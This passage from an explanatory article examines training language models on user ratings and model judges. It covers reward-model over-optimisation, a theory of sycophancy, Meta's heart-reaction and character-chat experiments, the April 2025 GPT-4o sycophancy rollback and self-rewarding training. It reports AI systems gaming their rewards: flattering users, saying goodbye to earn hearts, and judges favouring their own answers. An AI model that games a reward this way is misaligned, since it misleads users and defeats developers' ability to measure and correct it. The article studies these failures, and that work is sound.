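The study's main limitation is that the gold judge is a model. The curve describes the gap between a small judge and the ratings it learned from, assuming those ratings are correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention raters who choose answers that only appear to do what the raters wanted. If the manager approves drafts that promise repair dates that can't be met, her true outcome may start to fall well before the peak in the table.

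### What later work changes

Some developers now skip the separate judge and train the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, but this doesn't avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality and found that the curve that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

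Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, and min means the smaller of the two. The reasoning treats the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve. The best of many draws lies above the average by an amount that grows like the square root of the logarithm of their number, which is very slowly. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different answers, and they carry no information about the others. The comparisons therefore put one ceiling on the gain, and the allowed distance puts another.

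Under this rule, how far a policy can safely move depends on how much rating data the judge was trained on. With ten times as many comparisons, the policy can move about 2.3 nats further, which in best-of-n sampling means choosing from roughly ten times as many answers. A developer who trains a policy hard against a judge built from a few hundred of the manager's choices is likely to go past the peak.

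Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak reward, far better than a straight line or a square root of *M*. For their smallest judge, though, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the experiments support slowly diminishing returns more firmly than the exact formula. The researchers used no human raters, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. They leave tests with human raters and policy training for future work.

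Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that the judge that did best on a fixed test often didn't train the best policy. They worked on creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. The researchers then trained smaller judges to imitate it. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than those that gave only a verdict.

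Each judge then trained policies by picking the better story in each pair of newly written ones. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judge produced the better policy, according to the gold judge. In one of these comparisons, where the judges and policies all had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the reasoning judge reached a rating of 803, on a scale like the one used for chess players, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. The policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. Some half-trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than the finished versions, which were more accurate.

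This is good evidence against choosing a judge by its test accuracy alone, but weaker evidence against judges that reason. The two kinds of judge were trained in different ways, so reasoning may not be why their results differed. The gold judge was also a verdict-only model, and could miss the same flaws as the judges it favoured. The researchers repeated part of the evaluation with another judge, but the results were inconclusive.

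### When the ratings favour agreement

The scaling experiments treat the ratings as correct. Shapira and colleagues ask what happens when raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is true. They define a policy's sycophancy as its average rate of agreement with the user on requests where the user's stated or implied belief is false. In one of their test questions, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. Answering yes is sycophantic. If the user gives no hint of what they believe, the same answer reflects only ignorance, which the definition excludes.

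Their argument starts from idealised training, which multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β*r*), where *r* is the judge's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with the muscle claim half the time, and the judge gives every agreeing answer 1 point and every correction 0. With β = 1, agreement rises from 50 to 73 per cent, and with β = 2 it reaches 88 per cent. If the model had agreed only 2 per cent of the time, training at β = 2 would raise that to about 13 per cent. The same training therefore adds less sycophancy to a model that is already sure of the facts.

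Training increases agreement when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(β*r*) than corrections do. When training is weak, sycophancy grows if the judge scores agreement higher on average. Strong training gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few exceptional answers can reverse the effect. For example, a judge that favours corrections on average could still produce a sycophantic model if its top-scoring answers are flattering.

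The judge's bias toward agreement comes from the people who rated the answers, and only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can produce it. Agreement can win most of these comparisons and still get a lower average score, because in the Bradley–Terry model an answer that nearly always loses lowers the average more than one that wins narrowly raises it. For example, if four-fifths of agreeing answers beat a correction 65 per cent of the time, and the rest are so servile that they win only 5 per cent of the time, agreement wins 53 per cent of all comparisons. Its average score is still slightly below that of corrections, so weak training would make the model a little less sycophantic.

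Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the tilt is stronger when the person who wrote the request rates the answer, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks are riskier training data than the choices of independent annotators, because the person clicking is always the person who wrote the request.

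To measure how often judges score agreement above correction, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user, and publicly available judges scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The instructions may also have changed the answers' style, for instance by making the agreeing ones more encouraging, so part of the difference could come from a preference for style.

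They then applied best-of-n sampling to another model. Sampling more candidates increased sycophancy on the questions where the judge favoured agreement and reduced it on the rest. The rest were the majority, so following the judge made the answers to most questions more truthful. This fits the theory, though it tests only the direction of the change, not its size. The same model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning.

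The correction they propose is to subtract a penalty λ from the judge's score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from raising the rate of agreement:

λ = (1/β) log(*m*₁/*m*₀)

where *m*₁ is the average of exp(β*r*) over the starting model's agreeing answers and *m*₀ is the same average over its corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the muscle example λ is exactly 1, which cancels the extra point for agreement and leaves the rate at 50 per cent. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one this penalty produces has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would have given, so it should keep most of what the ratings taught. It does nothing about the sycophancy that was there at the start.

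Shapira and colleagues tested their account of the cause in experiments, but not this correction. They cite Papadatos and Freedman as evidence that such a penalty works. In 2024, that pair subtracted a measure of agreement from a judge's score and got less sycophantic answers from best-of-n sampling. Nobody has shown that the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one. The penalty needs a detector that recognises agreement, including agreement by leaving out awkward facts, and a policy in training could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes as it does the judge's. The developer also has to know which of the user's beliefs are false, and the manager's emails, unlike the test questions, have no answer key.

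## What has happened when products were trained on user ratings?

Companies that run chatbots are in much the same position as the manager. They collect millions of clicks but have no answer key for most conversations. Meta and OpenAI have each described what happened when they trained on those clicks. Outsiders can't check the figures, but the companies reported failures as well as successes.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

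Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 1 in 1,000 replies gets one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how a team at Meta trained the chatbot to earn more hearts and tested the results on its users.

The team chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. When a user's rate of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8 per cent higher, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. The team adjusted for how much people used the chatbot that day, but this is still a correlation. People who enjoy chatbots may give more hearts and come back more often, whatever the replies are like.

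The judge was a classifier built on a language model with 8 billion parameters and trained on a million examples. From up to ten turns of a conversation, it estimated the chance that the latest reply would get a heart. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85 per cent of the time. To test whether it could also predict how users would react to a new version of the chatbot, the team took ten versions, none of them trained to earn hearts, and compared the judge's average score for each with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

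The same judge was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. The replies it scored highest were warm and encouraging, and many were farewells. It also sometimes gave low scores to replies that rightly refused a request, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety judge to counteract this.

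They trained a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, using one judge each for helpfulness, safety and hearts. In every run, the helpfulness judge was weighted 0.7 and the safety judge 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At each step the model wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, subject to a KL penalty. The team then ran an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

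| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Increase in hearts | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Average score from the helpfulness judge | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase amounts to 280 extra hearts per million replies. The smaller increase is much less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 per cent. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every reply as independent even though one user can leave many hearts.

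The team reports that helpfulness fell by 4 and 16 per cent, but percentages mean little on a scale with an arbitrary zero point. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a better idea of the size. A gap of 0.25 points means that replies from the version with no weight on hearts would beat those from the strongest version in about 56 per cent of comparisons, which is a real loss but one that many users might not notice.

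### Why saying goodbye paid

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation that has gone well, and the last message is often a goodbye. The judge therefore learned to use goodbyes as a shortcut for predicting hearts, and a policy can raise its score by saying goodbye at any time.

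In one of the team's examples, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a question, such as whether the user needed more help.

The email assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the manager usually clicks thumbs-up on the last draft of an exchange, after the engineer has visited and the tenant is happy. Many of those drafts will say she is glad the problem is fixed. A policy trained on her clicks might then write the same thing to tenants whose boilers are still broken.

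Farewells probably explain only a small part of the 28 per cent increase. If the extra goodbyes earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for about 7 per cent of the increase, though this estimate leaves out farewells without the word "bye". Most of the increase seems to have come from tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

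The judge that predicted hearts was still reasonably accurate after the policy had trained against it. Its average score rose by about 18 per cent for the milder version and 33 per cent for the stronger one, both within the margins of error of the live results. It may well have overrated the endless goodbyes, which surely pleased few users. But overall, users gave more hearts to the version that the helpfulness judge rated lower, so training on a more accurate predictor of hearts would have had much the same effect.

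The team responded by putting less weight on hearts. At a weight of 0.1, they saw no repeated goodbyes, although "bye" still appeared almost three times as often as before. For future work, they suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness judge also gives a high score. That judge should mark down a goodbye to someone who has just said hello, but not to someone who is leaving.

### Four problems with clicks as a reward

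*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta product, which lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions of the underlying model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. They wanted to increase engagement, which they measured by breadth (how regularly people used the characters during a test week) and depth (how much active users used them).

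Each of the eight later versions went through a seven-day A/B test. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth, from version 14, and 19.4 per cent in depth, from version 13. Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements on both measures, but their detailed results show a small fall in breadth for version 8, which could have been chance.

Nie and colleagues trained the main judge on paid annotators' comparisons of pairs of replies. They preferred these because data on users' behaviour was noisy even after heavy filtering. They also trained classifiers to predict what users would do after a reply, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes or click thumbs-up. In a small study, these two classifiers largely agreed with the main judge about which versions were better. The team still concluded that such classifiers were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement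 learning, and gave four reasons.

One problem is delayed feedback. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question, then give one to the concrete answer that follows. The predictor therefore scores long answers higher than questions. If the email assistant asks the manager which flat she means, she will probably reply without rating the question, and the thumbs-up will go to the finished draft. The question gets no credit, even though it may have prevented a serious mistake.

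Another problem is the ending bias that Meta's other team found with heart reactions. People tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor learns to favour flattery and pleasantries.

The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose romantic conversations get nine thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down, and image requests get equal numbers of each. A classifier can then predict ratings fairly well by recognising which conversations are romantic, without learning what makes a reply good.

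Finally, the predictors gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply. A user who liked the first ten replies may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre eleventh.

Some of these problems would distort training more than others. When a judge compares several replies to the same message, the topic and the user's earlier mood are the same for all of them, so neither gives any reply an advantage unless the reply changes the subject or the mood. But the biases against questions and towards farewells directly affect which reply wins.

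Annotators' comparisons also had weaknesses. In one experiment, three annotators assessed each pair. Training a judge on their choices raised its accuracy by about 4 percentage points on pairs where all three agreed, but by only about 1 point when the team checked it against a single annotator's choice. Single opinions were too noisy to show clearly whether the judge had improved, and the manager's assistant has only her opinion to rely on.

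The judges also went out of date quickly. A judge trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 73 per cent of pairs in the September batch, but on only 56 to 58 per cent in the next three batches, which ran to December. When the annotators themselves were chatting with the characters, its accuracy fell from 61 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. Adding each new batch to the training data restored much of the accuracy on that batch. In an A/B test, training the policy on prompts from the latest version's conversations produced 10.6 per cent more depth than training it on prompts from earlier versions.

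### The version that scored too well

Version 12, released in November 2024, was the clearest failure. Depth fell by 2.9 per cent and breadth hardly changed. Before the release, the team used the judge to compare the new model's replies with the previous version's. On prompts from real users, version 12 won 70.7 per cent of comparisons, the highest rate for any version. On conversations from internal testing, it won only 43.7 per cent, so the judge rated it worse than the previous version.

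Nie and colleagues blame over-optimisation. They think reinforcement learning pushed the policy towards replies that the judge couldn't score reliably, and that the policy adapted too closely to the user conversations from which the judge's training data came. They don't give the mix of rewards used for version 12, but they cite that version's failure as a reason not to use the predictors of user behaviour as direct rewards, which suggests that the mix included them.

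They also mention overuse of emojis, but the evidence is confusing. They describe a spike in versions 11 and 12, yet their detailed results show emojis in about 17 per cent of version 12's replies, compared with 20 per cent of version 10's. A separate experiment showed that emojis can spread even when the judge doesn't reward them. The team removed all emojis from the text the judge read, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the policy was copying the style of the earlier messages in each conversation.

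After version 12, the team decided that the judge should favour a new version over the old one in no more than 65 per cent of comparisons, and ideally in about 60 per cent. There is little evidence for this limit. Version 14 exceeded it, with 68.1 per cent on user prompts, and still increased breadth by 8.8 per cent and depth by 11.2 per cent. Version 12 differed because its results on the two sets of conversations disagreed, whereas version 14 also did well on the internal set, winning 57.3 per cent of comparisons. A large disagreement therefore looks like a better warning sign than a high score, though one clear failure is weak support for a rule.

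The team still used the predictors of thumbs-ups and continued conversations as extra scores in *rejection sampling*, in which a model writes several replies to a real user's message and the developer keeps the best one for fine-tuning if it scores high enough. Here the clicks affect what the policy learns only by helping to choose among replies that a model has already written. In reinforcement learning, the policy can keep changing its replies to raise the score, so it has many more chances to find the judge's mistakes.

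### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind affected ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

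By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had already used such clicks in training. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described them as part of how the company taught its models to apply its principles. The statement also said that this update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

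OpenAI trains its models on many rewards at once, and their relative weights affect which replies are favored. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary reward, but the flattering reply scores 2 points higher on predicted thumbs-ups. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and predicted thumbs-ups have 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.8 to 0.4. With the same scores but weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.8 to 0.6. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, but it believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

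OpenAI calls this an "early assessment". It thinks each change may have contributed, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a general effect. OpenAI would need to compare versions that differed only in the thumbs reward to establish whether that reward caused the shift, and it reported no such comparison.

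OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which measure how a model responds to a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Expert testers who talked to the model didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but some thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

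The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to a summary in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI's own, vaguer explanation is that users who tried the model responded well. The difference matters because people can return to a product for reasons other than satisfaction with its answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which draws on the same investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at the company.

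### What OpenAI has reported since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback, without explaining what had changed, and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It also said it still looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

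OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three days later, is more specific about sycophancy. The company took conversations like those on ChatGPT, scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users.

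These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them itself and described the results from real users as preliminary. It also didn't say whether it used the same scoring method in training and in the tests. If it did, the tests would miss any flattery that the method fails to detect. OpenAI also still trained part of the system on data from users. It continuously trained GPT-5's router, the component that decides which model answers each message, on signals such as when users switched models, which replies they preferred, and measured correctness.

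For an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI created new evaluation sets, including one for a related problem, emotional reliance (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*). Counting thumbs-ups could easily miss this problem, because a user who has come to rely on a chatbot may keep rating it highly.

Rewards that don't come from user ratings can also favour surface features. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored outputs that mentioned the creatures higher than other outputs for the same task. The personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins.

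The model also mentioned goblins more often when the Nerdy personality was switched off. OpenAI had applied the reward only to that personality, but reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily confine a habit to the setting where it was rewarded. Some of the model's outputs also went back into its training data, which reinforced the habit. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already started training GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor.

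### When approval also decides the release

All three products had live tests with real users, but only one of those tests revealed the problem.

| Product | User signal in training | What the live test measured | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Hearts | Hearts | Reading replies and counting "bye" |
| Meta's AI characters, version 12 | Probably predicted user behaviour | Engagement over a week | The live test, after a warning from the judge's conflicting results |
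| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Monitoring after the full release |

The live test caught the problem with version 12 because it measured people's behaviour over a week instead of relying on the judge's score. But it measured only how much people used the characters, so a version that kept people chatting against their own interests would have passed.

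In its heart experiment, Meta's team trained the policy to earn hearts and also evaluated it by the number of hearts, so the live test was a success by that measure. The team had also proposed using the heart judge to block releases that would reduce the number of hearts. They recommended combining it with checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety, because on its own it would mainly reward a positive tone.

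A company can create this problem even if it never trains on clicks. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing which updates to release through A/B tests implicitly optimises a chatbot to keep its users. Each test selects only weakly, because the company has few versions to choose from. But if it builds each new version from the last winner, small preferences can accumulate over many releases.

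OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks to help train an update to GPT-4o, and counted them again in the A/B tests that supported its release. If users reward flattery, training on their clicks makes the model more flattering, and the extra clicks then count as an improvement in the test. Testing the update on more people would only have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much users liked it.

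## Can a model grade its own answers once the ratings stop?

Meta and OpenAI never ran out of clicks and could test each new version on live users. If the manager of the flats stops clicking, her developer could have the model judge its own answers. This can improve a model for a few rounds, but only on tasks where it is better at judging answers than at writing them.

### Training a model on its own scores

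In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on Llama 2 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers to requests and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had a model write a short justification and a score for answers that people had already ranked. They kept only the scores that put the answers in the same order as people had.

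This gave them the round 1 model. Each later round had five steps:

1. A separate model writes new requests that resemble the original ones.
2. The current model writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores every answer from 0 to 5 against a written rubric. It does this three times, because its scores vary, and the researchers take the average.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair. If all the scores are equal, the researchers discard the request.
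5. The model trains directly on these pairs, then becomes both author and judge for the next round.

Round 2 used 3,964 pairs and round 3 used 6,942. Earlier methods kept the judge frozen, even those that had trained it on a language model's feedback, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Yuan and colleagues wanted the judge to improve along with the model writing the answers.

Their rubric gives one point if an answer is relevant, another if it addresses a substantial part of the question, and a third if it answers the basics usefully. The fourth point is for a comprehensive, well-organised answer written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth is for one perfectly tailored to the question that reflects expert knowledge. No point depends directly on whether the answer is true. A polished email promising that the engineer will come on Thursday could score 5 even if no visit is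 scheduled.

The model's agreement with people depended heavily on the wording of the rubric. Before the model had seen any grading examples, its scores under this rubric, which adds up points, matched people's rankings on 65 per cent of pairs. With a different five-point prompt that described grades of quality, the same model matched them on only 27 per cent.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
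| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Pairs of answers ranked in the same order as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers, compared with round 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| School maths problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rate doubled, but this is only partly independent evidence that the model improved. GPT-4 did not grade the training answers, yet it may give high ratings to the same kinds of answers as the model that did. The answers also became more than twice as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to get higher quality ratings.

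Agreement with human rankings is better evidence, because people had ranked those answers beforehand. It rose by 3 percentage points over two rounds of self-training, a small gain that may be partly chance on a test of 541 examples. The human-based grading examples had already raised agreement from 65 to 79 per cent, so most of the judge's skill came from people.

The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. Three researchers judged each pair, and answers from later rounds won more often against those from a model trained only on the human-written answers. This suggests that people would prefer the later answers, though length can sway people too.

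The model did not improve on the tests with answer keys, which are the most independent of the tests. Its scores on maths, science and factual questions fell slightly, and its scores on a broad knowledge test stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues had not expected gains here, because few of the training requests resembled these tests. They conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

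The loop also used another company's model, Claude 2. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the new answers with the previous ones, and the researchers used its judgments to decide when to stop. They call their results preliminary and expect the gains to level off in realistic use.

### When grading helps

Grading adds no new facts to a model. It can help only if the model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them, as when someone can't remember a phone number but can pick it out of a list. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a measurement. (They are not the team that tested the talking robot.) Their *generation-verification gap* is the improvement that comes from keeping only the answers a judge approves:

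gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* filtered by *g*) − *J*(*f*)

Here *f* is the model that writes the answers, *g* is the judge, and *J* is the true quality of the answers, such as the share that are correct. In self-judging, *f* and *g* are the same model. If the gap is zero, training on the approved answers can't make the model more accurate, except by accident or by fixing things like formatting.

Suppose an assistant answers a certain kind of question correctly 70 per cent of the time. It writes four answers to each question, a judge marks each one right or wrong, and the system picks at random from the answers marked right. If the judge rejects all four, the system picks from all of them.

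In the first example, the judge is correct 70 per cent of the time and its errors are unrelated to the author's. Of every 100 answers, 70 are right, and the judge approves 49 of these and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. So 84 per cent of the 58 approved answers are right. The judge occasionally rejects all four answers, which brings the share of the system's choices that are right down to 83 per cent, a gap of 13 percentage points from the original 70.

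A second judge shares every one of the author's mistakes, so it approves all four answers every time. Its verdicts are also correct 70 per cent of the time, because 70 per cent of the answers are right. But the system has to choose among the approved answers at random, so the system's accuracy stays at 70 per cent and the gap is zero. The two judges are equally accurate, but only the first is useful for training.

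A model can also get worse if it makes the same mistake when writing and when grading. Suppose the email assistant has misread the lease, and three of its four drafts say that tenants must pay for boiler repairs. The fourth happens to say, correctly, that the landlord pays. If the assistant makes the same mistake when grading, it will reject the fourth draft and train itself to stop writing drafts like it.

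Song and colleagues measured the gap by having models write 128 answers to each question and then check them. On school maths, medium-sized and large models usually had a positive gap. The smallest models had none with nearly every checking method, even though they solved some of the problems.

Another test used small sudoku puzzles, where checking a finished grid is much easier in principle than filling it in. The largest model in one family solved only 9 per cent of them at the first attempt, but 26 per cent of the solutions it approved were correct. The two figures were almost the same for the smaller models in the family, which suggests that they couldn't check the grids reliably.

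On trivia questions, the gap was under 1 percentage point at every size, including for a model that answered 41 per cent correctly. This makes sense if a model that has never learned a fact can't recognise it either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports a clear gap in controlled experiments with invented facts, but only over a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. The trivia result may therefore reflect how often those facts appeared in the models' training data rather than a general rule about factual questions.

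The assistant faces the same limit as the manager when she clicks straight away. It may well recognise the most tactful of four drafts, but it can't tell which of four repair dates is right without the engineer's calendar.

### Why the gains run out

When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school maths, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. A model with 72 billion parameters reached this limit in about as many rounds as one with 7 billion.

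The four-answer example suggests one reason. Even with the useful judge, 16 per cent of the approved answers are wrong, and the model trains on them. If the judge would approve the same mistakes again, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones it can't detect, and grading will remove fewer errors each round.

The models' answers also became less varied. After several rounds, a model was more likely to solve a problem when given a few attempts but less likely when given many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't recognise some rare correct answers, so training settled on common wrong ones. Even a perfect judge can't pick a correct draft if all four contain the same error.

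An increase in accuracy doesn't always come from good judgment, so a developer who looks only at the scores can give the judge too much credit. After the first round, accuracy in the two smaller models rose by more than the gap could explain. The models had learned to put their answers in the format the test required, so some correct answers that the test had missed now passed.

Having the model judge its answers in more than one way can help. With one small model, keeping the answers it rated most likely to be correct gave a gap of 5.3 percentage points, and keeping those it scored highly after writing out its reasons gave 2.8. Keeping only answers that passed both checks gave 7.7, because the two methods made different mistakes and each removed some wrong answers that the other kept.

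Another problem is that preference pairs don't record how uncertain the judge was. Yuan and colleagues discarded exact ties, but they treated a pair with average scores of 3.7 and 3.3 as a win and a loss, just like a pair with scores of 5 and 0. If the closer scores had varied slightly the other way, the model would have trained on the opposite preference.

*CREAM* (2024) adds a consistency-based restraint to self-rewarding training, meant to make the model rely less on unreliable preferences. In a test with Llama 3, ordinary self-rewarding training lowered scores on four of five benchmarks between the second and third rounds, but only by about half a point each, which could be chance. With the restraint, scores rose on all five, by 0.6 to 2.5 points.

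The ordinary version in that comparison calculated scores from the probabilities the model gave to its answers. Results were worse when the model instead graded answers from a written prompt, much as in the method of Yuan and colleagues. By the third round, the model scored below its starting point on four of the five benchmarks, with a drop on one from 86 to 80 per cent. All five benchmarks have answer keys, so a judge's taste can't explain the falls.

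### Does a model favour its own writing?

Self-grading would be suspect if models were biased towards their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had three models compare summaries of news articles. Each model rated its own summaries above those by people or the other models. GPT-4, the strongest model, also identified its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy.

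The researchers suspected that models preferred their own text because they recognised it. They fine-tuned two of the models to change how well each recognised its own summaries, and the better a model did this, the more strongly it preferred those summaries. On one set of articles, they labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summaries falsely labelled as theirs.

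These judges were also inconsistent. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25 per cent of the time and Llama 2 did so 89 per cent of the time. Summaries also have no answer key, so it is hard to tell whether a model that prefers its own summaries is biased or just writes better ones.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using maths, coding and multiple-choice questions. Models that answered more questions correctly also judged answers more accurately. When the largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, chose its own maths answer over another and exactly one of the two was correct, its choice was right about 97 per cent of the time.

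The model did much worse when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Strong models make fewer mistakes, but in these cases this one still chose its own answer 86 per cent of the time in maths and 73 per cent of the time on general knowledge.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much a judge's preference for its own answers depends on having written them. They repeated four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries, with an extra control. Whenever a judge had written a wrong or inferior answer, they replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and had the judge vote again. A judge that favored answers only because it had written them should have voted for the replacements much less often.

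Judges favoured other models' failed answers almost as much as their own. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference went beyond what they showed towards other models' failures. In the repeat of the summary experiments, GPT-4 supported its own inferior summaries less than it supported other models' inferior ones. That result depends on GPT-5's verdicts about which summaries were better, since no answer key exists.

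Some real favouritism remained. When the large Qwen2.5 model got a maths problem wrong, it gave its own answer an average vote of 54 per cent, 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The sample included only 20 wrong answers, but the model showed a similar excess on general knowledge.

Favouritism matters less in self-rewarding training because all four answers come from the same model. If the model favours all its own text equally, no answer gains an advantage. Favouritism would matter if the developer asked the assistant to compare its draft with one the manager had rewritten, or trained it on every draft that scored above a fixed threshold.

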